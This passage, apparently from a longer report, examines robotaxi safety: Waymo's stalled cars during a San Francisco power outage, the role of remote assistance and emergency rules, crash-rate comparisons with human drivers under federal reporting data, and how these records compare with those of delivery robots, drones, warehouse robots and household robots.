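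Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes a car requested confirmation that it was safe to cross and waited at the junction until a remote assistant answered. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

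The first signals failed around noon, and for several hours Waymo noticed no serious problem. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and answers slowed down. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended the service and told its cars to park or return to their depots.

Waits grow long if requests even slightly exceed what remote assistants can handle. Suppose 70 assistants take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. At 100 requests a minute, hardly any car waits. At 150, only 7% more than the assistants can handle, the backlog grows by ten every minute. After half an hour, 300 requests are queued, and a new one waits more than two minutes. The waiting cars also hold up the traffic behind them, which may include other robotaxis that then need help too.

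More than 96% of the 1,593 stops of two minutes or more ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it seems to have counted stops as cars, since there were only 829 cars. Waymo says that some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals, and that ordinary congestion can also hold a car for two minutes.

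Photographs showed some robotaxis blocking others. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that staff may have to free these cars in a particular order, which is hard if the system treats each car as a separate case.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. The evidence mostly supports him. The cars could handle a dark signal, and a cautious request from any one of them was reasonable. But Waymo had kept a rule from when its fleet was small, and it took almost an hour to suspend service after requests surged. An outage on this scale would be a good test of Zoox's system for managing demand. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are in real time and, if necessary, will reduce the number of available robotaxis, bring in more staff or transfer work to another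 centre.

By the end of January, Waymo had added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. It had also built the system for marking a region without power, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of questions they send. These changes should make the same failure much less likely, but they also reduce human checking, so Waymo now relies more on the cars' own judgment at dark junctions. It has published no crash or near-miss figures for those crossings.

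### Whether assistants have a safety role

The companies insist that remote assistants advise the car and do not drive it. Waymo rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who monitor a flight throughout, because its assistants answer single questions and the car can reject their advice. In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance programme and confirmed that it followed industry best practice.

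Koopman agrees that the computer does most of the driving, but he objects to the idea that remote help is optional, like a quiz contestant phoning a friend. He says robotaxis are not currently viable for general use without it.

Two of Waymo's own cases support him. In Austin, a car passed the school bus after an assistant gave it a wrong answer. Markey's office cites this as a reason to doubt the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. A car can reject a path when its sensors detect a cyclist in the way, but it has little basis for rejecting the answer to a question its own software couldn't resolve. In the other case, the power cut, cars that had requested confirmation stayed where they were until someone answered.

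The companies' distinction still matters for some risks. If assistants can't steer, a delayed video feed is less dangerous, and a hacker who broke into the system could give a car misleading guidance but couldn't drive it into a crowd. An assistant's answers still matter for safety, though.

### When stopping is dangerous

Aurora's and Zoox's assurances also depend on the car finding somewhere safe to stop. A stationary car can cause a rear-end crash on a freeway or block an ambulance in a narrow street. Moving can be worse, as when Cruise's car tried to pull over with a woman underneath it. The safest action depends on what is around the car, but the car may have stopped because its software couldn't work that out.

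Waymo's representative told regulators in January that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances" during the power cut, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Officials gave details at a city hearing in March. SFCTA reports that at least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Waymo apologised and said that the surge had also slowed its hotline for first responders. It declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars, though two weeks earlier it had published the figures needed to estimate that ratio.

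California's new rules address several of these failures. The DMV now requires companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and to give them access to a manual override for moving a car. Local emergency officials can also electronically declare an area off limits. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave and stay out, although the cars may need longer to get clear. After a violation, the DMV can restrict or suspend the company's permit. When public safety requires it, the DMV can also limit the size of a fleet, where and how fast it drives, and in what weather.

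Until recently, companies had no duty to send anyone to the scene when their cars caused an obstruction, according to Conklin's *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (2026). Conklin lobbies for California's cities, which supported SB 1246, a bill to change this that is now law. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that companies face fines of up to $10,000 if their cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes, and that requirements for remote drivers and local support staff take effect in 2028. The fine would apparently apply to the 40-minute ambulance delay but not to a 20-minute one, though a delay that short could easily be fatal.

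Legislators also considered how many remote staff to require. An early draft called for at least one remote driver or assistant for every three vehicles, according to Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, which objected that the ratio ignored how often cars need help. Waymo would have needed about 1,000 people on duty, instead of 70, for its 3,000 cars. A later version, summarised by CalMatters, required enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. This is a better target because it is based on peak demand rather than average demand, but someone still has to estimate the maximum, which could approach the number of cars on the road in a citywide emergency.

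An earthquake would be harder for robotaxis than the power cut because it would block roads and damage buildings as well as knock out traffic signals. Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after such a poor response to a blackout, regulators should demand some proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Remote help and electronic exclusion zones depend on a working network, and the December outage also disrupted cellular service, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A car that loses its connection will try to pull over, and it may stop on a street that firefighters need.

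## Crash rates over hundreds of millions of driverless miles

A stalled robotaxi or a car in a closed lane reveals a fault, but it can't show whether the fleet hurts fewer people than human drivers would. That requires the fleet's crash rate, calculated from its crashes and miles driven, and a human rate for comparison. A crash rate also avoids one problem of the long tail, because any rare situation that leads to a crash is counted, even if no engineer had thought to list it in advance.

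### The Standing General Order

The crash count comes from NHTSA's Standing General Order, which the agency first issued in June 2021. The order names the companies that must report crashes, 106 of them by May 2026. For driverless cars, it covers crashes on US public roads in which the automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A crash can count even if the car touched nothing, as long as someone alleges that its driving contributed to it.

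NHTSA's current crash-reporting order, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. A company has five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or any vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Other crashes go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, the company must still report damage if its car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. Late or untruthful reports can bring penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

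The 2025 amendment relaxed the reporting rules. Companies previously had one day to report the most serious crashes, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. They also had to report trivial contact, and one company reported a car that had scraped its underside while turning into a car park. Most light bumps from other vehicles no longer appear in the reports, so the total numbers of reports before and after June 2025 are not comparable.

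The amendment may also have removed a few minor injuries from the data. Waymo says companies must report every crash with an alleged injury, but the current text doesn't seem to cover a gentle rear-end bump that leaves a passenger sore, does less than $1,000 of damage and sends nobody to hospital. More than half of Waymo's miles date from after the amendment.

NHTSA publishes the reports every month. Companies may ask it to withhold the name of the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA declined to make companies report near misses or total mileage. It described the order as an early warning of defects, not a tool for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. Anyone calculating a crash rate therefore depends on companies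 to disclose their mileage voluntarily.

### How to build a human benchmark

Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where its cars operate. They keep only passenger vehicles, leave out freeways, and divide the number of crashed vehicles by the number of miles.

The human benchmarks count crashed vehicles instead of crashes because an average crash involves about 1.8 vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's rate includes every one of its vehicles that crashes, so comparing it with 1.9 would make an average fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

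The next step is to adjust the human benchmark for where the robotaxis drive. Suppose that human drivers have six crashes per million miles in a city's centre and two in its suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre. Their average across the city is 2.8. If a robotaxi fleet does 80% of its driving in the centre, the fair benchmark is 5.2. Waymo makes this kind of adjustment for many small areas in each city, weighting the human crash rate in each area by the miles its own cars drive there.

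The last step is to correct for crashes that people never report. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes don't reach the police, so the true number is the reported number divided by 0.68, or 47% higher. Waymo applies this correction to its benchmark for injuries of any severity. It makes no correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

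### Waymo's results through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, roughly 100 million of them in the first half of 2026. The total excludes newer cities such as Dallas, where the cars have had less time to encounter unusual local situations.

| Crashes involving | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
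|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for the benchmark. These figures include crashes that other people caused and injuries to anyone involved, inside or outside the Waymo car.

The differences and percentages in Waymo's summary are enough to calculate the crash counts. For serious injuries, it reports 55 fewer crashes than expected, a reduction of 94.82%. Dividing 55 by 0.9482 gives 58 expected crashes, so 3 were observed. The rates for individual cities also imply three crashes, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco.

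If serious crashes happen independently and at a constant rate, the 95% Poisson interval for a count of three is about 0.6 to 8.8, which is 85% to 99% below the 58 expected. Chance therefore can't explain the gap, but the count is small enough that a few more serious crashes would noticeably change the estimated reduction. The count of 183 injury crashes gives a more precise estimate, with an interval of about 157 to 212, or 79% to 85% fewer than expected. These intervals don't account for errors in the benchmark.

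The count of three also depends on how Waymo classifies crashes. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if its report to NHTSA alleges a serious injury or a death and the police report rates the injury as incapacitating or fatal. If Waymo can't get the police report in time, it marks the severity as unknown. Federal data for 2021 to 2024 include two driverless Waymo crashes with an alleged serious injury, and there were two fatal ones in 2025. Waymo must have left out at least one of these four, probably because the police gave a lower rating or the police report was missing. Adding one crash would lower the reduction only to 93%.

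### Deaths

At least three fatal crashes have involved driverless Waymo cars. The Waymo cars were empty, and another driver appears to have been the main cause of each crash.

In January 2025, a speeding car hit six vehicles lined up at a red light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo car. The crash killed a dog and a passenger in one of the vehicles. Shaban, a reporter for NBC Bay Area, described it as the first fatal US collision involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat, and said the Waymo car was not to blame.

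The next death was in Tempe, Arizona, on 14 September 2025. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, and less than a second later another driver hit the motorcyclist and fled (Boing Boing, 2025). A Waymo spokesperson said the car was giving way to a pedestrian while turning right. The federal filing, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025), confirms the right turn but doesn't assign fault.

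In August 2026, a driver in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo car (Ardary, 2026, *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*). The Waymo car was in the opposite lane (CBS News, 2026, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*). Alvarez (2026) reports in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* that the car had slowed down. This is close to the sequence that Cruise's staff had called an "insane hypothetical" less than three years earlier.

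The 271.3 million miles include two known deaths, excluding the Dallas crash, which happened after June 2026 and outside the five areas. Human drivers in four of Waymo's areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in about 222 billion miles on ordinary streets from 2021 to 2024, or one per 45 million miles. At that rate, they would be involved in about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo drove. The 95% interval for a count of two runs from 0.24 to 7.2, so the data are consistent with Waymo having anywhere from 96% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers to 20% more.

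Waymo says it has driven too few miles to compare deaths separately. Its decision not to do so is right, and agrees with Kalra and Paddock's calculation that such a comparison can take billions of miles. Fewer serious injuries suggest fewer deaths, since both usually come from violent impacts. But the known deaths don't show this by themselves, and fewer injuries might not mean fewer deaths if a fault killed people without causing many lesser injuries.

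### The crashes that driverless cars avoid

Waymo also divides its injury crashes by type.

| Type of injury crash | Expected | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Secondary, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
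| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The reduction is largest where the car's own driving matters most, which fits Waymo's fatal-crash simulations. A car has less control over being hit from behind, and front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The same limit appears in head-on crashes, where Waymo's cars had nine crashes with an airbag deployment and 13 were expected. Chance could explain that difference.

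In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old child in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the cause.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measures what share of crashes belongs to each type. This does not require mileage, so the study can include every company that files reports. A language model sorted the written accounts into the categories that NHTSA uses for its national sample of police-reported crashes. The resulting data for 2021 to 2024 cover 828 incidents involving automated driving systems, 576 of them with no driver on board.

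Two differences between driverless and human crashes held under every definition that Jang tried. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large among driverless crashes as among human crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them, while human drivers hit the vehicle ahead as often as they are hit.

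Shares don't measure how often a fleet crashes, but these agree with Waymo's rates, because a crash type whose rate falls by more than average also makes up a smaller share of crashes. The single-vehicle result is more reliable than the one for turns across a path, because Jang could check the model's sorting against separate fields in the federal data. No field directly identifies turns across a path, and one of the indirect checks was consistent with no difference.

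Company wording affected the model too. In 26 crashes where the point of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, the model agreed only seven times, apparently because it followed the company's account. Jang therefore used the contact data for the rear-end result. Abrupt braking could also produce a low ratio by making other drivers run into robotaxis more often. Jang found no sign of this, since the driverless cars were stationary in 52% of the rear-end crashes and human-driven cars in 65%.

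### Independent checks

The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group that car insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' reports and removed crashes that an ordinary driver wouldn't have reported to the police. This let them account for unreported crashes without adding missing ones to the human figures.

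The researchers began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. After removing duplicates, incidents on private property, manual driving and events that weren't crashes, they had 736. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 159 of these. Sixty-four involved driverless Waymo cars, which had covered about 50 million miles.

Waymo's total crash rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human rate of 4.06. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower than the human rate. The total crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, based on two crashes.

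Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, and companies had redacted part of nearly every account. Teoh and colleagues found police involvement in 68% of the crashes they called reportable and only 16% of those they rejected, which suggests that their judgements were sensible. To reverse the result, they would have had to misjudge 139 of the 308 driverless Waymo crashes they excluded, because Waymo would have had about 203 reportable crashes at the human rate.

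The smaller sample is less informative about particular types of crash. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead twice, a rate 91% below the human rate. Other drivers hit them from behind 13 times, 40% below the human rate, although chance could explain that reduction. The rate of crashes with cyclists was slightly above the human rate, but there were only three. Waymo's own comparison covers over five times as many miles, so it is better evidence on cyclists.

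Insurance claims are a check that doesn't rely on crash reports. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, counted claims for harm to other people over 25.3 million miles. It found nine for property damage and two for bodily injury, rates 88% and 92% lower than for human drivers, according to Jang. Claims also reflect responsibility better than a count of all crashes. But the injury estimate is based on only two claims, where about 25 were expected, so its 95% interval is wide, from 71% to 99% fewer.

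Other academic findings are more mixed. In a 2024 study that Jang describes, Abdel-Aty and Ding matched 2,100 crashes of automated vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven ones. Automated vehicles were less likely to crash in most conditions, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk and about twice as likely when turning. The study mixed driverless systems with driver assistance that a human must supervise, so it is weak evidence about Waymo. The dawn and dusk result is still worth testing on driverless cars alone.

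Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 more recent crashes, between August 2025 and March 2026, that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. In one, a pickup truck went through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The review again relies on Waymo's own descriptions.

### How well the comparison survives objections

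Waymo counts its own miles, writes the crash reports and chose the benchmark. Its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. Repeating it would expose arithmetic errors, but not a false mileage figure or a misleading report, and Cruise left the worst part of a crash out of its filings. However, Waymo would have to overstate its mileage more than fivefold to produce the whole difference in injury crash rates. Hiding several hundred injury crashes would be even harder, because police officers, victims and insurers would know about them.

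The choice of benchmark matters more. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS's is 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of 1.47 in this roughly fivefold difference. Most of the rest probably comes from location, because IIHS used the average for the whole urban area and Waymo gave more weight to the streets where its cars drive most.

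Waymo's approach is better in principle, but it needs good estimates of human mileage in small areas. IIHS's average for all cities is 1.49, or 2.19 after correcting for unreported crashes. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 69% lower than the corrected average, compared with 82% lower under Waymo's approach. This is only a rough test of how much the choice of approach matters, because the years and the mix of cities don't match exactly.

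Neither benchmark matches every condition. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study were on streets with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with about 8% of human drivers' crashes. Slower streets make severe crashes less likely, and Waymo's adjustment for location can account for only part of this effect. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, which suggests that its cars may do more of their driving at riskier hours.

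Another complaint is that the average human driver is a low standard because it includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that this is the driving its cars replace, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Teoh and colleagues accept the comparison as useful but say that beating it doesn't make a fleet "safe". Swiss Re partly addressed the objection by adding a second benchmark of newer cars, from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. This benchmark accounts for better vehicles but doesn't separate careful drivers from careless ones.

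Driverless cars have better injury figures partly because they are often empty. Every human-driven car has at least one person in it, but 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes in the IIHS study involved an empty car. Among the more serious crashes of driverless cars, Jang found an injury in 44% of those with an occupied car and 14% of those with an empty one. For human-driven cars, the share was 66%, and empty cars explained about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars.

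Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are also down by 82%. This is a strong reply, and a rough calculation supports it. If all of Waymo's crashes had caused injuries as often as those with occupied cars, its injury crash rate would rise from 0.67 to about 1.04 per million miles, still 72% below its benchmark. Even with the lower benchmark based on IIHS's data, the reduction would be about 52%. Waymo's injury crash rate is therefore lower with either benchmark, though how much lower depends a good deal on the method.

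Waymo's comparison covers only ordinary streets, because the company has driven too few freeway miles for useful results there. About 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the areas IIHS studied happened on freeways. A good record in city traffic is little help in judging how the same software handles roadworks at 65 mph, so the published rates don't resolve the concern behind California's freeway ban.

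A crash rate also misses dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash, such as a robotaxi passing a stopped school bus or entering a closed lane. Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if someone alleges that the car caused them, because police data on human drivers also leave out vehicles that made no contact. This makes the comparison consistent, but it can't show whether robotaxis cause more collisions between other road users than human drivers do.

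Such a hazard will eventually raise the injury rate if it is common enough, but a fault that injures a child once in 500 million miles would have had a 58% chance of injuring nobody in Waymo's 271.3 million. Even if it had injured one, that would have been only one crash in a total of 183. Regulators can therefore reasonably accept that the fleet has fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still ban it from a particular kind of road.

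### Other companies and the missing data

No other company's record supports a comparison like Waymo's. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't tell how common their crashes are, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

A short list of crashes from Zoox or Tesla could mean careful driving or very little driving. Zoox had 53 crashes in the IIHS sample, ten of which a person would or might have reported to the police, but this count includes crashes from both driverless trips and supervised tests. The IIHS data end in 2024 and don't list Tesla separately.

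Cruise is a partial exception, because it said in 2023 that it had driven more than five million driverless miles. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a human driver would or might have reported, which is about eight per million miles, or roughly six times Waymo's rate. The comparison is rough because Cruise's mileage is a round number and most of its crashes were in San Francisco, where driving is harder than in Phoenix. Even so, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 1.56 per million miles. In 2020, the two companies' disengagement scores had been within 5% of each other.

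Analysts can easily miss the smaller companies in the federal data because companies report driverless cars differently. Waymo enters "none" as the operator type for its driverless cars, whereas Cruise always entered a remote operator. Selecting only crashes with no operator therefore yields 455 Waymo incidents and one other. When Jang used a broader definition and excluded Waymo, the remaining driverless cars also seemed to hit the vehicle ahead less often than other vehicles hit them. The ratio was 0.14, but its 95% interval ran from zero to 0.45, and it combines companies whose systems may differ greatly.

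The Standing General Order doesn't cover crashes in China, so it provides no crash count to compare with the distance Baidu reports for Apollo Go.

Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every company to report its monthly mileage, broken down by location and by whether a human was supervising. They also want it to forbid companies from redacting the entire account of a crash. NHTSA has kept the present rules for now, though it plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. It says it can ask for mileage when it investigates a company, but only investigators see those figures, so the public can't use them to calculate a crash rate.

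## How the driving record compares with those of other robots

Researchers can compare Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers because driverless cars have been in use for a long time, the law requires crashes to be reported, the miles driven are counted, and there is an estimate of how often people crash on similar streets. No other kind of robot seems to meet all four conditions.

| | Published use | US duty to report failures | Count of exposure | Human benchmark |
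|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | 271.3 million miles (Waymo, June 2026) | Federal, for crashes | Miles, which Waymo publishes by choice | Human crash rates on similar streets |
| Delivery robots | 22 million km by one company | Some states | Distance and road crossings, from one company | None |
| Delivery drones | Over 130 million miles by one company | Federal, for serious injuries and costlier damage | Miles and deliveries, from companies | None for the same task |
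| Warehouse robots | A million robots at one company, with no total of hours | Federal, for severe injuries at work from any cause | None | Injuries in warehouses without robots |
| General-purpose robots run by learned models | No total | None specific to them | None | None for injuries |

### Delivery robots and drones

Small delivery robots travel mostly on pavements at low speed. Starship Technologies' *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026) reports more than 3,000 robots, 10 million deliveries, 22 million kilometres (about 14 million miles) and roughly 200 million road crossings. The crossings are an unusually good measure of exposure because each one involves the same kind of danger. Outsiders have no similar count of how often Waymo's cars encounter stopped school buses. Starship's announcement doesn't give the number of injuries or collisions, so readers can't calculate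 an injury rate from it. If none of the crossings had ended in a serious injury, the rule of three would put the rate below about one in 67 million crossings.

Reports of failures are scattered. In spring 2026, a 150-pound robot made by Avride bumped into a woman from behind in Philadelphia and scratched her. She made about ten phone calls to find out who should record the incident, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* (2026). The federal consumer safety agency suggested trying NHTSA, which said that a slow robot travelling mostly on pavements isn't a motor vehicle and referred complaints to state and local authorities. Pennsylvania requires companies to report incidents within 24 hours, and Avride had done so, filing the state's first official report. Avride has no public figures for the other cities where it operates.

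Drones have a longer record. Zipline, which began by delivering blood in Rwanda and Ghana, has flown more than 130 million autonomous miles and made over 2.5 million deliveries, according to Scientific American's *Drone delivery has reached America's backyards*. In January 2026, the company said it had flown 125 million miles without a serious injury. Wing, a Google offshoot, has made almost half a million deliveries, and Amazon about 16,000.

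The trade publication DroneLife compares this with 120 million miles of American driving, which it says typically result in about 600 crashes, 100 injuries and at least one death. The absence of deaths means little, since human drivers would have about a one in four chance of covering 125 million miles without killing anyone. The absence of serious injuries is more impressive, because at the rate Waymo uses for human drivers on city streets, that distance would result in about 27 crashes with a serious injury or death.

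But a car shares its road with other people for the whole trip, while a drone over farmland has almost nobody to hit. A fairer benchmark for the drone would be the harm vans and motorcycles cause making the same deliveries. In addition, most of Zipline's miles come from an older aircraft that drops parcels by parachute. Its suburban American service uses a different aircraft, which hovers about 300 feet up and lowers a box into the customer's garden, so the old miles are limited evidence about the new service.

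*§ 107.9 Safety event reporting* (eCFR) requires the pilot responsible for a small drone to tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within ten days about any serious injury, loss of consciousness or damage to other property above $500. Delivery companies fly beyond the pilot's sight under individual approvals and waivers, whose terms may differ. A proposed rule, Part 108, would give these flights a common framework and, according to Pilot Institute, expand the reporting of safety events. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026.

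### Warehouse robots

Driverless cars have logged far fewer hours of use than warehouse robots. At an average of 25 miles per hour, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have taken about 11 million hours. Amazon says it has deployed more than a million robots, and a million robots would log that many hours in half a day.

Those hours provide little evidence of how a robot would handle unfamiliar situations, because the company builds the surroundings to suit the robot, and children don't run into its path. Amazon Robotics' *DeepFleet* (2025) describes models that learned to predict robot traffic, one of them using about 5 million robot-hours of data. In these models, the floor is a map of fixed points, and a robot can only move forward, turn, load, unload or wait.

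Employers must report severe work injuries to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), whether or not a robot was involved. The reports cover amputations, the loss of an eye and hospital admissions in 32 of 54 states and territories (*Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry*). In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) found 77 robot accidents in these reports from 2015 to 2022. Mobile robots caused 23 of them, and the injuries were mostly broken legs and feet.

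*Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger sample of 1,076 injury claims, 87% of them involving robots fixed in one place. Yearly claims fell by 51% over the period. Suresh and colleagues think safety standards may have helped, but they couldn't calculate a claim rate because they had no reliable count of employees. Injury claims are also a poor measure of robot failures, because they include workers who strained their backs while loading parts, and in 19% of cases the robot was switched off.

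The closest thing to a human benchmark is a comparison of whole workplaces. Greenwood, Burtch and Ravindran found 40% fewer severe injuries in Amazon's robotic warehouses than in its traditional ones, but 77% more non-severe injuries, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025). Robots took over the heavy lifting and long walks, but some workers then had to pick items two or three times as fast, with more repetition. A count of collisions would have missed injuries from this faster, more repetitive work.

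### General-purpose robots

Some companies now use learned models to control robots that could in principle do many jobs, but their public record consists mainly of demonstrations. Understanding AI (2026) describes one of the better ones, in which the company Physical Intelligence had robots attempt ten household tasks, such as peeling an orange and turning a sock inside out. The robots succeeded 52% of the time and took four to ten times as long as a person on nearly all the tasks. Teaching the sock task alone required 176 successful examples.

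A robot with a 52% success rate fails so often that developers don't need to search for rare failures. Reliability becomes the harder problem in long jobs because errors accumulate. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step job without a mistake only 37% of the time.

Hardly any of these robots work freely among the public. Agility Robotics keeps its two-legged warehouse robots in enclosures, away from workers. The company 1X plans to put robots into homes by the end of 2026 but will exclude families with young children from its testing. That limit is sensible, but it means the tests will provide little evidence about homes with toddlers.

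### Lessons that carry over

Like self-driving cars, other robots keep encountering new kinds of situations as they spread. On 22 March 2026, a Serve Robotics delivery robot drove through the glass of a Chicago bus shelter. Two days later, a Coco robot hit a different shelter. In GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), Vijay Kumar, the dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, compares these crashes to the edge cases of self-driving cars. He suspects that the light and the season contributed, because dirt and snow make the glass visible in winter and rain then washes it clean.

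Serve's chief executive said three sensors meant to cover for one another had all failed at once. Their failures were apparently not independent, since several sensors can miss clean glass in dull light. In Coco's case, a remote operator had chosen to go through the shelter to get around a post. Human help failed there much as it did in Austin, where a Waymo assistant misjudged a school bus.

Hardware can also fail in ways that appear only with long use. Agility's robots developed a fault that a short test would almost certainly have missed: they began to collapse when they crouched. A circuit board in the leg had flexed over thousands of steps until a cable came loose. When the robot stood up again, the cable reconnected and the fault disappeared.

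A good average record can hide a failure that recurs in one situation, as in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's example of the fallen motorcyclist. Coco said its robots had completed more than a million miles of deliveries and that this was the first incident of its kind. Both statements could be true even if a robot would drive into clean glass every time it encountered it in dull light.

Serve slowed its robots near bus shelters, and Coco told its operators never to take a robot through one. These fixes may be too narrow, as Waymo's were, because shop fronts and office doors are also made of glass. A doctoral student in Kumar's laboratory is working on an ultrasonic sensor that could help with glass anywhere. To test any of these measures, a company would have to count how often its robots pass clean glass and how often they hit it.

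Koopman says aviation would never have become so safe if engineers had waited for planes to crash before fixing problems. He wants companies to look for edge cases before they cause trouble, and to have independent checks.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike kitchens, roads have lanes, signs and shared rules that most people follow most of the time. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* argues that humanoids have a harder job than cars because homes and construction sites vary far more than highways. Agility Robotics' *The Realistic Pathway to Home* argues that movement is also simpler for cars, because they can only go forwards, backwards, left and right.

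When a self-driving system's confidence drops, the car can often, though not always, stop safely. Most two-legged robots have to balance actively, so one that loses power falls over, possibly onto someone. A hovering drone also needs power to stay up. Wheeled robots stay upright without power, but they can't climb stairs.

The rare events also differ in type. Voxel51, which makes software for managing visual training data, argues that a driving system's edge cases tend to be things it sees, such as a donkey in the road. A robot's edge cases come more from combinations of its position, its action, what it is touching and what it has already done. If it grips a cup slightly wrong, it enters a state that its training examples hardly covered, which makes the next error more likely. A car can drift into unfamiliar states too, but it normally avoids touching things, while a household robot has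 to touch them to do its job.

The tail may also have a different shape. *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* cites Sumedh Sontakke's description of it as "long and fat", meaning that a robot meets very many distinct problems, each quite often. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of problem, each occurring once per 1,000 hours. A new fleet will meet ten new kinds an hour, which makes it nearly useless. After 10,000 total hours (100 hours each for 100 robots), the rate falls to one new kind every 2,200 hours. A fat tail is thus worse than Koopman's heavy tail at the start but much better later, provided developers can fix each problem once it appears. The same article warns that resolving one corner case often takes a lot of data on it.

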